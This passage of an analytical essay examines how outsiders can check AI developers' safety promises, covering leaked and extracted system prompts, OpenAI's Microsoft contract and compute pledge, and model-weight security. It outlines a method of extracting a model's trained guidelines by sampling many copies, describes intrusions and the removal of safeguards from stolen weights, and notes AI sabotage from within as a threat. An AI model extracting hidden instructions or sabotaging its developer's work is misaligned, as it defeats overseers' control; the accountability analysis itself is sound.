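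xAI did not start publishing the prompts until another failure three months later. In May, Grok's account on X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, put its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter review of future changes. This gave outsiders something they could test, since anyone who extracted Grok's instructions could compare them with the published text.

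xAI's account of a third incident showed that a published prompt is a reliable guide only while it matches everything the running system receives. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI deleted a published instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company later attributed the posts mainly to a code update that had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours.

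Soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss noticed that the model kept referring to a "soul overview" when he asked about its instructions. He gave many copies of the model the same opening words, reduced the randomness of their output, and kept the passages that matched. He posted the result, a long statement of the values and priorities Anthropic wanted Claude to have, on the forum LessWrong. The model had absorbed the text so thoroughly in training that it could recite much of it, even though the text was not in the system prompt.

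Agreement between copies of one model is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could all invent the same text. Within days, Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed on X that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it. She said such extractions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate, and promised to release the full version.

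Anthropic published the document in January 2026 as Claude's constitution, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The company had kept revising it after Weiss's extraction, so the published text cannot confirm every sentence he recovered. His extraction revealed what Anthropic was aiming for but did not expose a broken promise. Testing was needed to show how well Claude met those aims.

When the Meta standards leaked, Willison's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) asked for this kind of openness. He understood why Meta kept the standards confidential, but thought such documents were some of the best descriptions of how AI systems can be expected to behave. Meta's standards would have been much harder to extract from a model than Claude's principles, because they told human trainers which answers to accept. A model can learn from those decisions without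 being given the rules behind them.

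## OpenAI's contract terms with Microsoft

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's terms with Microsoft from a former executive's notes, documents OpenAI gave investors, the two companies' announcements and a lawsuit. Two of the reported terms bear on OpenAI's safety promises. One let Microsoft block mergers, although OpenAI had promised to help a safety-minded rival that got ahead of it. The other tied the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, to about $100 billion in profits.

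### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a nonprofit. The charter warns that late-stage AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

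Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and now runs Anthropic, has said that he began drafting the charter and pressed for the clause that became known as "merge and assist".

Outsiders would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI. Whether OpenAI had stayed free to keep the promise is a simpler question, and a contract can help answer it.

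### Microsoft's power to block mergers

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that OpenAI had signed away part of that freedom in 2019. They drew on notes Amodei kept about his time at OpenAI, which were part of a collection of more than 200 pages that colleagues had passed around Silicon Valley. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of such papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The investigation also covered OpenAI's computing power for safety research and its approval of new releases.

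In spring 2019, OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Amodei had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates, but many on the safety team feared that Microsoft would insert terms overriding OpenAI's ethical commitments. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the assistance clause at the top, and Altman agreed to preserve it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman does not remember this, according to the New Yorker.

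Altman's response addresses the confrontation but not whether Microsoft held the power. People do forget arguments from seven years ago, but that doesn't settle whether the contract contained the provision. The New Yorker paraphrased the provision without quoting it, so this is still an insider account, though it rests partly on written notes. Amodei's account calls for some caution because he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but he had worked to bring the deal about and was in a position to read the contract.

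If the provision was as Amodei described it, the promise had become at least partly conditional on Microsoft's agreement, though "eighty per cent" is Amodei's own estimate of the damage. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with the other project, which would have been the fullest kind of help. But the published clause does not mention merging, and OpenAI could have stopped training competing models or lent researchers to the rival without a merger. Smaller kinds of help might also have needed consent, because Microsoft came to hold exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and handing models to a rival could have infringed them.

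OpenAI was still citing the clause publicly in 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure designed to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Readers could not have known that an investor might be able to veto the most complete form of assistance. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the clause out of the new principles it published in April 2026, so the reported veto matters mainly for judging the years before that.

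### Two meanings of AGI

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on AGI from the beginning. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

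This arrangement protected the nonprofit's control. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could deny Microsoft access to its most powerful systems just as they became most dangerous. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but it capped investors' returns, and the board had a duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of their profits. A term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018 told potential investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

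How much protection this gave depended on what counted as AGI. The charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies set a different test. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents OpenAI had given investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the report described a combined test, in which systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and produce those returns.

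Suppose OpenAI had built a system in 2027 that could do most office work better than people but cost more to run than it earned. The charter's definition would have let OpenAI declare AGI and end Microsoft's rights, but the reported test would have required it to show that the system could generate about $100 billion in profit. At the time of the report, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. The cap on returns was meant to limit investors' claims on the company, but the reported definition made their full return a condition for the nonprofit to recover the technology.

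Using a number was commercially reasonable. Willison points out that a contract which depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's wording, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about OpenAI declaring AGI too early. A company that had invested billions would not want its rights to depend on a partner's opinion. But the number measured what investors stood to gain, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. It also left room for dispute, because someone would still have had to judge how much profit a system could generate.

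### What later documents confirmed

In October 2025 the companies announced new terms as part of OpenAI's restructuring. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit kept control, and Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that important rights depended on AGI. OpenAI would still declare when it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration. The companies did not define AGI or say who would choose the panel.

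The announcement also indirectly revealed some of the old terms. OpenAI listed panel verification among the changes, which supports the reports that it could previously decide alone. It also wrote that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted this.

The new terms weakened the original safeguard because a declaration of AGI could no longer take the models away from Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to models and products, including model weights, would last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Verified AGI would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first.

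In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but again did not disclose it. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced another amended agreement. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read that wording as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls it "an apparent reference" to the clause. It also reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to an undisclosed total.

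The 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as the charter. The Information was describing the 2023 agreement, so if both accounts are right, the companies began with the charter's definition and added the profit test four years later.

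| Reported term | How it first came out | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone could declare AGI | Press reports | Strong support from the October 2025 announcement |
| AGI meant outperforming people at most valuable work | The Information, 2024 | Yes, for the 2019 contract |
| AGI also required about $100 billion in profits | The Information, 2024 | None from the companies |
| Microsoft could block mergers | Amodei's account, 2026 | None in the companies' October 2025 announcement |

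### How contracts get out

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft could keep the contract's terms secret by controlling only its own staff, because the other company had copies too, and lawyers who read them. Investors also want to know what a company has promised to others before they put money in, and the $100 billion figure came from papers that OpenAI had distributed for this reason.

Lawsuits can then make the text public. *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required lawyers to make admitted exhibits public by 3 p.m. each day. GeekWire had already reviewed more than 200 documents about Microsoft and OpenAI, many of which became public through the case in January. But lawyers choose exhibits to win an argument, so even a large collection can leave out terms that matter for safety. The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle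 with Elon Musk* (2026), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

A press report of a contract term is weaker evidence than the contract itself. Earlier in the same litigation, Musk's side relied on news articles to argue that OpenAI had told investors not to back its competitors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called newspaper articles "classic hearsay" and noted that Musk's company had produced no investor declarations, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The Information's report is better grounded because it cited specific documents, but outsiders still cannot check the wording around the $100 billion figure.

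This case only partly supports the hypothesis that contracts leak. The profit test came out within two years, but the reported merger veto took almost seven, and the full 2019 contract became public through a court. Even Musk, a cofounder who had put $38 million into OpenAI, was arranging in May 2023 for his lawyer to inspect documents about Microsoft's rights.

Contracts also show who holds a power, but not whether they have used it. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute a deal between OpenAI and Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion, but Directions on Microsoft notes that Microsoft took no legal action. Even an unused power can matter, as Fortune described OpenAI's sole power to declare AGI as a possible source of leverage over Microsoft and reported that it had caused tension between the companies, although OpenAI had not declared AGI.

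The merger veto could have mattered most in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reports that the board approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic and replacing Altman as chief executive. The idea did not get far, so Microsoft may never have needed to block it. Semafor attributes Microsoft's influence in those days to its threat to hire Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, which did not depend on the contract.

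## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people would get a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Former and current staff have since said that the team leading this research got far less, but no internal document confirming this has become public. OpenAI maintains that it is keeping the promise, which was worded loosely enough that both claims could be true.

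### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a new team led by cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. The team had four years to work out how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

OpenAI worded the promise in two ways. In the opening paragraph of its announcement, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" ("compute" means computing power). Further down, it said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

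The words "secured to date" base the pledge on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, regardless of what it acquired later. Two weeks after the announcement, Leike said in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that the phrase covered everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered. He preferred to compare the pledge with the company's earlier spending on alignment, and said the pledge would far more than triple it.

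The phrase "over the next four years" is harder to interpret. OpenAI could have meant that it would reserve a fifth of those chips for the whole period, or that it would use up an amount equal to a fifth by July 2027.

The announcement also left open who would get the computing power. In Filan's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), another podcast interview, Leike said it would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". He told Wiblin more clearly that it was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and a team with more experience of large training runs might then use much of the computing power on it.

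### What staff said they received

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2024), cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never set the promised fifth aside. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. In 2023 Leike had been confident of getting even more than the promised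 fifth if his team had a good plan for using it.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. One said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. The timing matters for judging why OpenAI didn't provide the computing power, but all of them agreed that the team never received close to the promised fifth.

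They spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both, as OpenAI had not yet released former staff from its exit terms. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, reported that four people who worked on the team or closely with it put its share of the company's compute at between 1% and 2%, instead of the pledged fifth. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

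The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Fortune's six, so they cannot be counted as ten independent witnesses. Members of the team were well placed to know what they had asked for and what they got. Calculating a percentage also requires the company's total computing power, which OpenAI has not published, and the quoted passage does not show how the four knew that total or which month they meant. The refusals are therefore better supported than the figure of 1% to 2%.

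### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise, NDTV reported. He described the commitment as "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years, and wrote that OpenAI had always meant it to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. He did not say how much OpenAI had allocated so far.

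Leike's interviews support part of this defence. A year before the dispute, he said publicly that other teams might use the computing power, though he had the most reason to want it for his own team.

But Kwon also replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety", a much broader term. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. If those efforts count towards the fifth, OpenAI could meet the pledge without giving any extra computing power to superintelligence alignment.

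Altman loosened the wording further on 1 August. His post, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, described the pledge as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", omitting "secured to date". He was probably abbreviating. The senators had dropped the same words from their question, and Tech Brew later described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Read literally, he was promising a fifth of whatever OpenAI had at the time of the post, which would exceed the 2023 pledge if its capacity had grown.

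OpenAI also disputed part of the New Yorker's account. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the denial comes after a statement that researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work. The denial does not clearly cover the figure of 1% to 2%.

### What a fifth could mean

Invented figures can show how much depends on the pledge's wording. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its capacity later grew to 400. The real figures are not public, but capacity certainly grew. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told investors it had been "rapidly and consistently" adding capacity.

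If OpenAI reserved a fifth of the original chips throughout, alignment research would get 20 units a year. That would be 20% of the company's capacity at first but 5% once capacity reached 400 units. If OpenAI instead owed 20 units in total and spread them evenly over four years, the research would get 5 units a year, or 1.25% of the 400-unit capacity.

OpenAI could also have left most of the 20 units until the end. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of it in the fourth.

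The table compares these readings and Altman's wording with the reported share of 1% to 2%. For now, it counts only the Superalignment team's computing power toward the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | Units due each year (invented) | Share of capacity at 100 units | Share of capacity at 400 units | Would a share of 1% to 2% break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, reserved for four years | 20 | 20% | 5% | Yes |
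| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 | 5% | 1.25% | Yes at 100 units; at 400, only if the share was below 1.25% |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the fourth year | 1 in each of the first three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.25% in the early years | No |
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20, rising to 80 | 20% | 20% | Yes |

The pledge is easiest to test if it meant reserving the chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity when it made the pledge, it promised the team 20. Its capacity would have had to grow to 1,000 units for those 20 to be only 2% of it. A tenfold increase in the ten months the team existed is hard to believe, so on this reading OpenAI almost certainly gave the team less than it had promised.

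If the pledged total was to be spread evenly, it is less clear whether OpenAI fell short. Five units are 2% of 250 and 1% of 500, so even the top of the reported range would have been too little if OpenAI's capacity was below 250 units while the team existed, and even the bottom would have been enough if capacity was above 500. The team disbanded less than a year into the four-year period, so the lower capacity figures are more plausible, and OpenAI probably fell short on this reading too.

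If OpenAI planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, neither news report shows a breach. Fortune's sources compared the team's allocation with the right base, the computing power secured as of July 2023. But under that plan, the team would have been due only a small part of the total in its first year, so it would have been far below a fifth when it disbanded even if OpenAI was on schedule.

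Murati's reported reply to Leike makes this last reading less convincing. If she had understood the pledge as one that OpenAI could fulfil in 2027, she could have told him to wait. A fixed 20 units would also have become easier to provide as capacity grew, so she would have had little reason to call the promise unrealistic. She, at least, seems to have taken it to mean something much larger. But her reply is one side of a private conversation, paraphrased by a magazine, and it can't establish what Altman or the board intended.

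If other teams' work on superintelligence counted, contrary to the table's assumption, the Superalignment team's share could have been 1% without breaking any version of the pledge. But on the most demanding reading of the 2023 text, those teams would have needed to use another 18 or 19 units a year while OpenAI's capacity was still 100. That would be a surprising amount of alignment research outside the team OpenAI had set up to lead it. Neither Fortune's sources nor the New Yorker's, as quoted, described anything on that scale, but they may not have known what every other team was doing.

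A team's share also depends on whether it is measured in chips or in computing power, because newer chips can do more work. If a company has 50 old chips that each do one unit of work and 50 new ones that each do three, it can do 200 units. A team given 20 old chips would have 20% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power. OpenAI never specified which it would count, and the New Yorker's sources, as quoted, did not say which they had counted.

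### The missing allocation record

OpenAI must have had much of the information needed to settle the dispute, since it set computing budgets every quarter. But no public record lists the chips it had or had ordered as of 5 July 2023, the computing power each project used in each later quarter, and the projects OpenAI counted towards the pledge. The insider accounts are good evidence that the team felt it got less computing power than it was due and that managers repeatedly refused its requests, but they don't show what share the team received.

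This case falls between the two groups in the hypothesis about which promises leak. The complaint became public within a year because people who had expected the computing power knew they weren't getting it, and several were willing to talk. The figures that could confirm it have stayed private for more than three years. Even a leaked budget for the Superalignment team would be only partial evidence, because it would leave out the company's total computing power and the work of other teams.

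OpenAI could have avoided most of this by promising a named team a fixed amount of computing time each quarter. The team could then have checked the promise against its own usage. A percentage is harder to check because anyone checking it needs to know the total it refers to, the date of that total and the period it covers. Counts of model incidents have a similar weakness when a developer does not publish how often people used the model.

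A developer can also meet a vague promise with computing that nobody had in mind when the promise was made. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August OpenAI's own figure for the overhead of its new monitoring. The figure resembles the fifth pledged in 2023 only by coincidence, and it is a share of something different. An overhead is normally a percentage of the work being monitored, so 100 units of work would need 20 more for monitoring, which is a sixth of the combined 120. Monitoring would be hard to count as research on aligning superintelligence, the purpose OpenAI gave in 2023, but it could easily count as one of the "safety efforts across the entire company" in Altman's later version.

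The four years end in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can argue that it still has time to provide the rest. After that, outsiders will still need the allocation record to find out whether it did.

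## Security of model weights

A developer may not notice a theft of its model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. By contrast, the OpenAI researchers who were short of computing power knew it because managers kept refusing their requests. Developers have promised since 2023 to guard against theft of weights. Several security failures at AI companies have become public, but most involved messages, conversations or business records. A former OpenAI employee's testimony to the US Senate comes closest to showing a broken promise about weights, but it lacks the dates needed to establish whether one was broken.

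The main reason to protect weights is that anyone who has them can remove most of a model's safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers don't cover a copy running elsewhere, and the developer cannot recall that copy.

### RAND's five security levels

The American research institute RAND offered a common scale for these protections in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). The report defines five security levels by the strongest kind of attacker that a company could probably keep out.

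| Level | Strongest attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies, when the target is a top priority |

The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. One weak point can leave a company at a lower security level than its best defences would suggest. The level each developer has reached is not public, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only estimate it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for the highest level, is a first version.

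### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Google comes closest to using RAND's scale directly. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*, published in April 2026, raised the standard for models that people could misuse to "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, this level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Because Google added the "+" itself, anyone checking a leaked security review against the promise would need Google's definition as well as RAND's. The commentary also criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

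The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls once a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version.

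Anthropic has published more detail about which attackers it means to stop. Its ASL-3 standard belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most kinds of employee, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing specific targets. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

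That version also required Anthropic, if it could not meet the standard, to put equally strong temporary measures in place or, if it could not do that either, to delete the weights. A leak could have shown whether it complied. Anthropic also expected that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or closely related tasks. A leaked staff list could have shown whether it was near that range, although a company can employ plenty of security staff and still have poor security.

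Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but lets it change the specifics. Anthropic says that security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 would probably be necessary for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate the work of large research teams. But the policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry and does not commit Anthropic to it. A leaked memo in which Anthropic admitted that a foreign intelligence agency could steal its weights would therefore be alarming, but it would not show that the company had broken a promise.

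Anthropic sets more ambitious targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. By July 2027 it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The roadmap records that in May 2026 the company moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September to put resources into the wider list. In October it reported that it had built a prototype of highly secure research systems but had not concentrated on the matching physical security. Outsiders learned all this from Anthropic, which set the goals and graded its own progress.

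### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's amendment of 14 May 2025, which excluded all "sophisticated" insiders from the ASL-3 standard, was also visible in its published text. Anthropic defined "sophisticated" by access rather than skill, so the term included anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered employees who had no such access and could not request it.

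The importance of the change depends on how many employees could request access, which Anthropic did not say. If 20 out of 1,000 could, the standard still covered nearly everyone, but if 500 could, it excluded half the company. Anthropic called the revision "minor" and wrote in its changelog that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model.

Anthropic also argued that theft by insiders added little to the two dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that an unguarded model might help large numbers of people with weapons, which Anthropic thought more likely to happen through a widely shared way of bypassing the safeguards than through theft. The second was that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from within, which does not require theft.

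This reasoning is fair for a model that has just crossed the ASL-3 threshold. But the standard had to remain adequate until a model reached the next threshold, such as the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. A model just short of that would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign government. The exclusion also fits poorly with Anthropic's promise to stop organised criminals, who might try to use an employee with access.

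The timing of the amendment raised further suspicion, because eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. Anthropic may have weakened the requirement because it could not meet the old wording, or it may equally have met the old wording with temporary measures that would have slowed research too much to keep. An internal security assessment from early May could show which explanation is right, but none has leaked.

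### OpenAI's intrusion, a memo and Senate testimony

In July 2024, Cade Metz reported in the New York Times that an intruder had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided not to announce the breach publicly because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. Metz cited two anonymous sources.

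The intrusion did not test a promise about weights, because the intruder never reached them and OpenAI did not sign the White House commitments until that July. It did show that an incident known to everyone at the staff meeting could stay out of the press for about 15 months. OpenAI's exit agreements, which banned criticism for life, were in force for most of that time.

The intruder may still have taken something valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) distinguishes weights, which exist as a digital file, from the methods and know-how that improve AI systems. Know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of it in a brief conversation. RAND has defined five separate security levels for it. A company could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose much of what a competitor would need to build a similar model.

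Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher dismissed by OpenAI, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that he had written an internal memo the year before calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key research secrets. He said he first shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to members of the board a few weeks later because of a major security incident.

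The New York Times linked the memo to the messaging intrusion, but OpenAI said it had dealt with that intrusion and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If both he and OpenAI have their dates right, he was referring to a second, later incident. OpenAI also disputed his description of its security. The memo has not become public, so outsiders cannot see what weaknesses he identified or whether he compared them with OpenAI's commitments. It concerned weight security, but calling that security "insufficient" against foreign actors is a judgment, and the White House commitments did not specify which attackers a company had to withstand.

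William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there, made a more specific allegation to a Senate subcommittee that September. He testified that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so.

OpenAI had promised the White House that it would limit access to model weights to people whose jobs required it. That would be hard to reconcile with hundreds of engineers having a way around the controls. Saunders spoke publicly, under his own name, about his own access, which makes his account stronger than an anonymous report of someone else's opinion. But he did not say when the weaknesses existed, and he worked at OpenAI for only about seven months after it made the promise.

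GPT-4 was also a poor example for this purpose, because the text that OpenAI signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any released at the time and named GPT-4 among those already released (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). If the weaknesses exposed only GPT-4 and older models, OpenAI could say that it had kept its word. Saunders's phrase "most advanced" could include a newer, unreleased model. A dated list of who could access which weights would show whether one was exposed, and a company's security team ought to have such a list.

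### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023, Meta announced its LLaMA models and began giving the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone leaked the weights online, where anyone could download them.

Even this leak did not show that Meta had broken a promise about weight security. Meta made its White House commitments more than four months later, and it had deliberately sent the files to people outside the company. Whoever posted them violated Meta's conditions of access. The leak showed that Meta could not keep control of files it had given to many outsiders. A promise to protect unreleased weights also means little for a model that the developer intends to give away, and that July Meta made the weights of the next version, Llama 2, available for public download.

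The public learned about the LLaMA leak because the person who posted the weights wanted others to have them. A criminal group hoping to sell a stolen model, or a government hoping to use it secretly, would have good reason to hide the theft. The LLaMA leak is therefore a poor guide to how often thefts of weights would become public.

### Two security incidents in October 2026

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents reached sales, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that Cathedral had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*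 (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside security research, which Cathedral denied.

Anthropic's promise concerned the systems that protect weights, which a company can reasonably guard more closely than its sales records. The intrusion doesn't show that the two were connected, but it is a reason to ask how well Anthropic separates them. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, adds that Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off the access the same day. That would be mildly reassuring about its monitoring, but the evidence for both the detection and the safety of the weights is Anthropic's own statements.

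The second incident was at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged an engineer with secretly installing an audio recorder in one of the company's conference rooms, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI discovered the device on 30 September, reported it to the FBI and fired the engineer. Agents arrested the engineer on 9 October.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This was more cautious than Anthropic's denial, as one would expect during an investigation. A recorder in a meeting room could capture research secrets but not weights, so the alleged plan did not test the controls around the models. It was somewhat relevant to a related White House commitment, to run a strong programme for detecting insider threats. OpenAI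 says it found the device a few days after the engineer planted it. According to the complaint, however, the engineer had been near the room about six times in September without permission to use it.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes an incident closer to a model itself. In April 2026 an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company began its limited release. Weeks earlier, internal files containing information about the model had been accidentally exposed. Anthropic had failed to control who could use the model, but a developer can cut off an unauthorised user's access. It cannot do that to someone who has a copy of the weights.

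Outsiders might not hear about a theft of model weights. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as such an incident only if the access results in death or injury. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defined these incidents more broadly, to include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

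### What companies disclose about weight security

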